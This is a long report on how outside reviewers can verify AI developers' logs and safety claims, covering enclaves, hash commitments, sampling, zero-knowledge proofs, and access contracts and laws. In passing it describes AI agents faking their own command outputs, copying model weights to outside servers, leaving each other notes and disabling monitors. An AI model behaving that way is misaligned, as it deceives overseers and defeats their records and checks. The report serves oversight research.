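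The comparison with financial auditing fails in other ways too. Accounts have a fixed form, and a bank or customer can often confirm the payments a company receives, whereas agents working inside a developer's systems may leave no record outside them. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors and can tolerate many small ones, but a reviewer who misses one agent run among 40,000 may miss the one that copied a model's weights.

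Reviewers disagree about whether the audit is a good model for their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and it draws many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verification and auditing. She says AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are far too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have investigators form hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways, as scientists do.

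Cotra's objection is strong against a claim like "catastrophic misalignment is very unlikely", which no set of records could settle. It is weaker against "no agent in these tests reached an outside host in March", which the model request above could test fairly well. A reviewer could audit claims about events and leave claims about motives and future behaviour to open-ended research. But a developer might then offer mostly claims that are easy to audit.

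Cotra also wants outsiders to see the evidence so they can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are competent. Financial audits mostly work differently. Auditors keep their working papers confidential, and readers rely on shared standards and on the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms. Under AS 3105, auditors who disclaim an opinion because the audit's scope was restricted should not list the procedures they performed, since the list might make the disclaimer look less serious.

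AI reviewers have no comparable standards or inspectors to vouch for them, so they need to publish more of their work. Even Wijk and colleagues, who described their methods at length, did not release their code or the prompts they gave their analysis agents, as Cotra acknowledges. Redactions left readers of METR's November report on Anthropic with even less. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the published report "is missing too much".

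## Checking records that cannot leave the company

Once a reviewer has taken a copy of a log, the developer cannot be sure of getting it back. Many developers therefore refuse to share copies, even with reviewers whose questions they are willing to answer. Several arrangements let a reviewer test the records while they stay at the company. These arrangements differ mainly in how much the reviewer must still take on trust.

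### Reading on the premises

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer visits the company, reads the records on its machines under a confidentiality agreement, and leaves without a copy. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document review rooms, escorts, background screening, accounts that expire automatically, and a record of which files each visitor opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter agreement.

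Reviewers may read the records during a visit to the company, on a machine that holds them, with employees as escorts and a log of the files they open. These measures protect the company, but reviewers still have to trust that the screen shows the original records and that the machine holds all of them. The log also lets the company's staff see which suspicions the reviewers are following. The main burden is the time the visits take for reviewers and their escorts.

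Reviewers who read records in a company's secure room can still investigate only the questions their agreement covers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but a longer stay would not have given them the training records, because training was outside the agreed scope.

### Sending in code

A reviewer can also write a program, send it to the company, and receive only the result. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial of this method at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The trial used PySyft, a software library from the nonprofit OpenMined.

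Dailymotion put a dataset on a secure server that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. It gave outside researchers made-up data for developing their code. The researchers wrote code to test whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos and sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation. Dailymotion's staff read both and let the code run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. They never saw the real data, so neither side needed an extensive legal review.

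The reviewer has to trust the company to run the program unchanged on the complete data and to return the real result. Beers and Toner note that a company could game such an audit by deleting logs beforehand, and they hope that later versions will guard against this. Mock data can also mislead the reviewer. If every transfer in a mock log is marked "success" or "blocked", but the real log also contains "partial", a program that counts successes will leave out the partial transfers without an error message.

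The company also has to check the program's output, because a program described as counting rows could print them instead. But filtering the output can amount to redacting it. Suppose 3 of 10,000 agent runs copied a model's weights to an outside server, and the company blanks every count below 10, a common kind of privacy rule. The reviewer would see a blank and couldn't tell whether the count was 0 or 9. The most serious events are often the rarest, so this rule tends to hide the results that matter most. It would help to agree on the rule before anyone runs the program, apply it only to counts of people, and print zeros so that a blank means the count was at least 1.

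In the deployments Beers and Toner describe, the company could reject any question, so a reviewer's published list of refusals should include the rejected programs.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a closed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can also give a reviewer evidence of which program ran. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of the enclave's software and signs the list of hashes. Anyone can then check the signature against the certificate and the hashes against those of published software. In this process, which engineers call remote attestation, the chip signs rather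 than a company officer.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). "Double-blind" means that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, ran the test. The general procedure has five steps:

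1. One party rents an enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties check the chip's signed list of software.
3. Each party uploads its files through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the testing code.
4. Each party reads the other's code. A party may black out some of its own code if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
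5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The technical report gives neither the model's scores nor the number of prompts, so the trial is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini.

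In principle, someone could defeat an enclave only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer colluded. The trial required more trust than that because Google owned the model, supplied the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. Some of Google's code for running the model was also proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI went ahead knowing this. The arrangement probably protected well against the main worry, which was prompts leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a company determined to read them.

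Enclaves used to be expensive for this work. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 they paid on an ordinary GPU, and was about 110 times slower. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU.

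GPUs with built-in enclaves have removed most of that overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent, though they cite the chip's maker, NVIDIA, rather than a measurement of their own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. It also warns that enclave designers have been giving up resistance to physical attacks to keep the overhead low. A reviewer should therefore be wary of an enclave in the developer's own building.

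The main remaining burden is people's time. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK's AI Safety Institute in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The rehearsal used an old public model and five rows of public data, and took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. Participants in the Google trial also name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

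Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a lightweight model and ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves of that size to future work. Tools for inspecting the internals of a model in an enclave are at an earlier stage. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for this, with limits on what can leave the enclave. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface as a design not yet built or tested. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations that will inform voluntary standards.

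These trials all tested models, but an enclave could also run a reviewer's query on a log. The reviewer would then know which program ran and the hash of the file it read, but not whether someone had edited the file beforehand.

### Committing to a log

A developer can rule out later edits to a log by publishing a hash commitment, a short value computed from the whole log. Suppose the log has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records from March. The developer hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. After twenty rounds of pairing, one 32-byte hash remains, called the root of the hash tree, or Merkle tree. On 1 April the developer publishes the root and the number of records.

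In May, a reviewer asks for record 618,402, the row in which agent A17 fetched the answer file. The developer sends the row and 20 further hashes, 640 bytes in all. The reviewer then works up the tree:

| Step | What the reviewer does | Records that the added hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hashes the row | None |
| 1 | Joins the result with the first hash and hashes the pair | 1 |
| 2 | Does the same with the second hash | 2 |
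| 3 | Does the same with the third hash | 4 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | Does the same with the twentieth hash, then compares the result with the published root | 524,288 |

In symbols, with H for the hash function, ‖ for joining, and sₖ for the k-th hash from the developer:

h₀ = H(record)

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ) or H(sₖ ‖ hₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to 20

The record's number determines which of the two orders applies at each step, so the developer can't present a different record as number 618,402. If h₂₀ equals the root, the record is the one the developer committed to on 1 April. To pass off an altered record, the developer would have to find different data that produces the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function. Doubling the length of the log would add only one hash.

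The 20 hashes don't let the reviewer read other records unless a neighbouring record is short and predictable. In that case, the reviewer could guess its text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Developers can prevent this by adding a random string to each record before hashing it.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that such a commitment proves a record existed in a particular form by a certain date and that any change since then would be detected. It doesn't prove that the developer logged every event. If the system had never recorded A17's download, the tree would have one record fewer and every check would still succeed. The commitment also doesn't prove that a record was true when the system wrote it. If A17 had faked the output of its own command, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack, the tree would preserve the faked output.

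The developer can also edit records before it publishes the root. At one event per second, 1,048,576 records take about 12 days to accumulate. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) shorten this interval in *Agent Flight Recorder* by computing a root for every 100 events and linking each root to the one before. Their recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to the time most agent actions take. They altered synthetic logs of 10,000 events at ten different places, and the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

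A developer that keeps the root on its own servers could replace both the log and the root, or show different versions to different reviewers. In the same tests, the recorder detected none of the cases where reviewers were shown different versions until the roots were on a public blockchain, and then it detected all of them. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing one root on Ethereum costs about $7, and publishing 1,000 roots on a cheaper network built on top of it costs $2.30 in total. A reviewer and a developer can instead use a timestamping service they both trust. Publishing roots is already routine for website certificates. *Right to History* (2026) points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses hash trees to protect billions of these certificates.

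Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. They also leave out the model's reasoning, partly because of privacy and intellectual property, so a reviewer couldn't use the commitment to check a chain of thought that the developer supplied later. Nor does a commitment force a developer to hand over records. If the developer loses or withholds one, the reviewer knows that it existed but not what it contained.

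### Drawing records after the commitment

A developer that has committed to its log can still choose convenient records from it. Suppose 1 percent of the 1,048,576 records, or 10,486, show forbidden transfers. The developer can give reviewers 300 harmless records, and all of them will match the root.

As with a numbered list of runs, the reviewer should therefore draw records at random only after the root is public. By then the developer can't replace a bad record, because the replacement wouldn't match the root. As in the earlier sampling examples, 300 draws have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad record. If one is drawn, the developer has to show it or refuse. The reviewer should count a refusal as a failed check, because otherwise the developer could hide a bad record by refusing to show it.

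The random numbers must not depend on the root alone. If they did, the developer could change one of the random strings in the tree, compute the new root, see which records it selected, and try again until the draw missed every bad record. If each draw had a 5 percent chance of missing them all, this would take about 20 attempts on average, which a computer could make in well under a second. The design in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by combining the commitment with a number from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule, using a round that comes after the commitment. The paper's prototype generated its random numbers locally, so it did not test the beacon.

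*ReplayAudit* also shows how a reviewer can sometimes test whether committed records are true. In its setting, a company that fine-tunes a model for a client commits to a record of every training step and saves the full training state at intervals. The auditor selects some steps, restores the nearest saved state before each one, repeats the computation, and compares the results with the records. In a random audit of a model with 7 billion parameters, this method exposed a false report of how much one step had changed the model.

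An auditor who draws only a few steps would still miss many false ones. If the auditor draws ten of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5 percent when there is one and 41 percent when there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried drawing more often from steps with unusual statistics. When the fault was an altered learning rate, this cut the audit time by 49 percent in one setting and 67 percent in another. When the company had skipped updates in a way that didn't look unusual, the audit took 38 percent longer than with uniform draws. They set the number of draws using their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

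This scheme gives the auditor access to the model, its saved states and the training data, so it suits a paying client better than an outsider who isn't allowed to see the weights. It would also work only partly for agents, because a reviewer with the exact inputs and settings could repeat the model's computation but couldn't make an outside website respond as it did during the original run.

Asking for particular records can also show the developer what the reviewer suspects. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor uses private information retrieval to fetch entries from a database that the provider has committed to, so the provider cannot see which entries the auditor wants.

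### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a reviewer that a statement about secret data is true without showing the data. The developer first commits to the data, such as a model's weights. The two sides agree on the statement and express it as a computation. The developer's computers then produce a proof, and the reviewer's computer checks it against the commitment.

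The reviewer doesn't have to trust a cloud provider or a chip manufacturer, but does have to check that the computation matches the claim. Suppose a developer proves that no agent reached an outside host through the web browser tool in March. That could be true even though agent A17 reached one through the command line.

The main objection is the amount of computation that proofs require for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical for this reason to prove the whole training of a large language model. They instead prove a property of the finished model, such as its score on particular text. For text of 512 tokens, proving the operations they covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

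At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, proving that a model really produced a transcript of a million tokens would take about three days:

(1,000,000 ÷ 512) × 131 seconds ≈ 71 hours

This estimate is probably too low even for a model of that size, because it treats each stretch of text separately, while a model's output also depends on earlier text. The 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would take more than ten years on the same equipment, and many of them were longer than a million tokens.

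Some published speeds are also projections. *NanoZK* (2026), which is meant to expose providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, measures complete model blocks only up to 128 units wide. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, uses 768, so the figures for a model the size of GPT-2 are estimates.

Proofs about logs should need much less computation than proofs about a language model's execution, because counting rows takes far less work than running the model. A developer might prove that exactly 212 of its committed records show a successful transfer to an outside host, without revealing any of them. The count would still include any false records of such transfers. Bindschaedler and colleagues list as future work a related kind of proof, which would show that an event took place and complied with a policy without disclosing the event's content.

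### Starting before an incident

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies could rely on them at scale. The Google trial has since partly addressed these concerns for a small model. On-site reading and submitted code already work, and hash commitments need few enough resources that any developer could adopt them.

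But commitments are useful only if the developer makes them early. A root published after an incident shows only that nobody changed the log after publication, and the changes that matter would have come earlier. If OpenAI had published hourly roots for its package store and kept the individual hashes out of the agents' reach, the investigators could have checked whether agents altered the message board in the week before OpenAI copied it, instead of having to judge how likely that was.

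The developer also decides which systems' records go into the tree. If it leaves out the network gateway's records, for example, a reviewer can confirm that every record in the agent log is unchanged but has no committed gateway records to compare the log with.

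## Contracts and laws that decide access and publication

To read a developer's logs, an outside reviewer needs either a contract with the developer or a law that forces the developer to hand them over. The best-known outside reviews of 2026 depended on contracts. A published hash can show that nobody has altered a log, but it doesn't give anyone the right to read it.

Those contracts used to be much stricter about publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and makes whatever they discover by using an unreleased model confidential. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by both clauses who caught an unreleased model sabotaging its monitors could not have published the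 finding without permission, or told readers which clause prevented it. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cited reports by METR and Apollo Research that were published after such a review.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much more. Reuters reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

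At the end of the month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding". One of the measures is independent evaluation, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should do it. A developer could arguably comply with a week of black-box testing, so the clause adds little to what the companies had already promised.

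### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the nonprofit research lab Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on what Apollo will see. Another of the four, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models.

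| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Material seen | Relevant code and datasets, training runs with available reasoning and rewards, queries to versions saved during training | Samples of saved versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
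| Duration | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks from early December | Not specified |
| Who chooses the staff to interview | OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest names | Not specified | OpenAI | Not specified |
| What OpenAI may withhold | Material that is technically infeasible to supply, a security risk or protected intellectual property | Anything outside the "agreed access" | Anything beyond the agreed material, since OpenAI decides on further requests | Not specified |
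| Who controls the text | Apollo, after redactions | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions and without results on internal-only models | Goodfire, after redactions |

"Not specified" means that OpenAI's outline of that project gives no detail. Some rule may still apply, because the announcement also includes common protocols for staff discussions, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

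The biggest gain over the Hugging Face investigation, which excluded training, is access to records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run and can revise its searches and experiments along the way. If METR finds agents leaving each other notes, it can check earlier versions of the model to see when the behavior began, but it would need a new agreement to look for the behavior in a different run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but have not agreed on its scope.

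Transluce has published the most detailed terms. It can ask for more material during the six weeks, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Many reviews don't list refused requests. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace.

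The clause on internal-only models could hide the most from the public. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but may publish results only about released models. Under such a clause, Wijk and colleagues could have said very little about the Hugging Face attack, because almost all the agents involved ran on HPIM, which OpenAI never meant to release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee could therefore act on a finding about an internal model, but outsiders could not tell whether it should have acted.

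### Redaction and what employees say

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News reports that OpenAI also promised not to withhold data merely because it might look bad.

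This limit will be hard to enforce, because damaging evidence from inside a company is usually also confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that one training method made a model three times as likely to disable its monitor. The chart showing this would embarrass OpenAI and also reveal how it trains its models, so OpenAI could in good faith ask Apollo to remove it as a trade secret. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess it, but readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement.

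Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can do with information from staff. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. If OpenAI has not approved that engineer for interviews, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing it substantively, according to NPR. If the engineer is approved, Apollo can ask for the details, but to publish them it needs either independent evidence, such as the monitor's records, or OpenAI's formal attestation. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so if that weekend is outside the agreed periods, Apollo may have to rely entirely on the attestation.

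Some rule of this kind makes sense because employees can be wrong. But while a financial auditor can check what employees say against the company's books or with its bank, Apollo may have only OpenAI's word. Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what an employee said, and in a small team it may be easy to work out who said it.

*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason concerned information shared in an outside collaboration on safety, and that the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to reviewers. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified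 without knowing what the three shared. Even if it was, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say less.

### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The evaluators are meant to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. In October, the details of what they could see and how they would report it were still unsettled. Outsiders did not yet know how long Faculty would stay, who would choose its interviewees or what Anthropic could withhold.

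Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, while the nonprofits with which Anthropic was discussing pilots would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluator firms it had not worked with before, while the two sides built a working relationship. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic could block a report by the firm it pays. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

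METR has had broader access at Anthropic since October and takes no payment for at least some of its work there. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. An agreement like this prevents the company from attributing statements to the reviewer that the reviewer hasn't approved, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can publish everything it wanted to include.

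### The dispute over who controls publication

Despite the September promises of editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has previously worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

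The replies don't fully contradict the Reuters account, because a company can influence a report in several ways:

| The company's right | What it could do with an unwelcome finding | Where the right appears |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Remove the evidence if it is confidential, and sometimes the finding too | OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce |
| Ban on a subject | Keep every result about that subject from the public | Transluce's work on internal-only models |
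| Approval | Stop the whole report | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts; Anthropic's terms for new firms |

A company's right to redact confidential information can come close to a right to approve the report, depending on what "confidential" means. If it covers only trade secrets, a reviewer can publish most of a report over the company's objections. If it covers all non-public information, as in the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation, the company can remove almost anything the reviewer learned inside the company. Anthropic says that METR controls what METR publishes, yet Anthropic redacted a lot of METR's November report. The statement is consistent with the redactions if Anthropic means only that METR writes the conclusions.

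Companies can also influence a report without a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, who was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A reviewer who expects to need the company's permission again may soften the wording without being asked. Wijk and colleagues admitted that a similar worry influenced their drafting.

### Commercial ties

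In September, evaluators issued a public letter setting minimum conditions for their work, including independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. Tom's Guide describes an open letter from evaluators, apparently the same one, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

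Accenture fails that test because of its joint business group with Anthropic. It could lose far more than the evaluation fee if a harsh report damaged the partnership, though this doesn't mean that Faculty's staff will hide anything. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, so US law bars those auditors from selling the same client many other services, such as bookkeeping or financial system design.

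Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's training, but hiring a company to help debug models does not by itself provide an independent check on them.

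The nonprofits METR and Transluce have a different weakness. They don't take OpenAI's money, but they depend on the company for computing power and for permission to review its systems again. The letter's ban on other business wouldn't end that dependence.

### The November terms against the September pledge

The strongest case for OpenAI's agreements is that they give outside reviewers more access than before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. There were exceptions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. But under the agreements, Apollo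 and METR will see records of the training itself, and Transluce will read raw chains of thought and a large number of past transcripts.

Mowshowitz calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI arranged them voluntarily. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who considers METR's scope extremely narrow but the projects a reasonable first step towards broader ones. OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would cover more models and show how test results affect release decisions.

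The critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or open another file the same day. Assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and Transluce has to wait for OpenAI to decide on each request for more material.

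Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was still happening after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Both men have a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

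The restrictions matter most if a developer has something to hide. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that, for a truly independent evaluation, Apollo wants all the data, logs and documentation that would be useful even if a developer were trying to conceal unfavourable information. In the same article, John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that might do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to pass that test, which only this kind of access would reveal.

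Mowshowitz notes another gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, an assessor could learn a great deal about the models in the test run that set off the June alert and still have no mandate to ask whether OpenAI's on-call team was right that the run could continue.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Different terms make sense for different questions, since Goodfire needs activations and Transluce needs test records. But they also make it hard to tell whether an assessment is narrow because of its question or because OpenAI restricted the assessor. OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and it could start in 2027 by letting assessors add questions and extending publication rights to cover internal-only models.

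### What the law can demand

A reviewer can refuse a bad contract but can't force the developer to offer a better one. Governments can compel some disclosure, but most AI-specific laws require documents and reports rather than raw logs. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Law or power | Who receives the material | What it reaches | Confidentiality | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
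| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Required documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance, which could include logs | Duty to protect trade secrets | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The same | The same |
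| California's SB 53 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks, reports on models, summaries of internal risk assessments, reports of certain incidents | Companies may redact published documents; incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and an office in the state's financial regulator | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Companies may redact published documents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
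| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | FTC staff | Documents, electronic records and testimony, including logs | Generally closed to the public | Court order, then contempt |
| Civil lawsuit | The opposing party, its lawyers and experts | Relevant records, including logs | Court orders can restrict who sees them | Court sanctions, up to losing the case |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Before sending it, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

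The article doesn't mention logs. A request for every agent transcript from March would probably be too broad, because the Commission must show that it needs the information. If a provider had reported that no agent left the test environment during a particular test, a request for that test's network records would be much easier to defend.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the information it received is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. An organisation like METR could then study a model without the developer's invitation, although the Commission would decide the terms and the experts would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Neither article provides for unannounced inspections of a company's offices.

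Under Article 101, a provider with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million for withholding information, supplying a misleading answer or denying access to the model. The fine applies to negligence as well as intent, so a provider that forgot to search one of its log systems could be liable for an incomplete answer. The provider can contest the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU.

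Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI report to the AI Office on their models, and their reports should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples have only about a 5 percent chance of showing a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of outputs (1 − 0.99⁵), but the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are also harder to slant than examples the developer chooses.

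The Act also largely excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover HPIM because it was an internal research model. The Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, took part in the same attack, so records of the attack are relevant to the risks of a product. Until somebody tests that argument, the EU's power to obtain logs is weakest for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

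### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before releasing them. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement could cover a model like HPIM, but the state receives only a summary.

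Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. Goyal, Cen and Ho write that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The invented agent A17 would not trigger it either, because it broke a rule and fetched a file but hurt nobody.

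A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule covers only the information removed from the document, so it doesn't require the company to keep the underlying logs.

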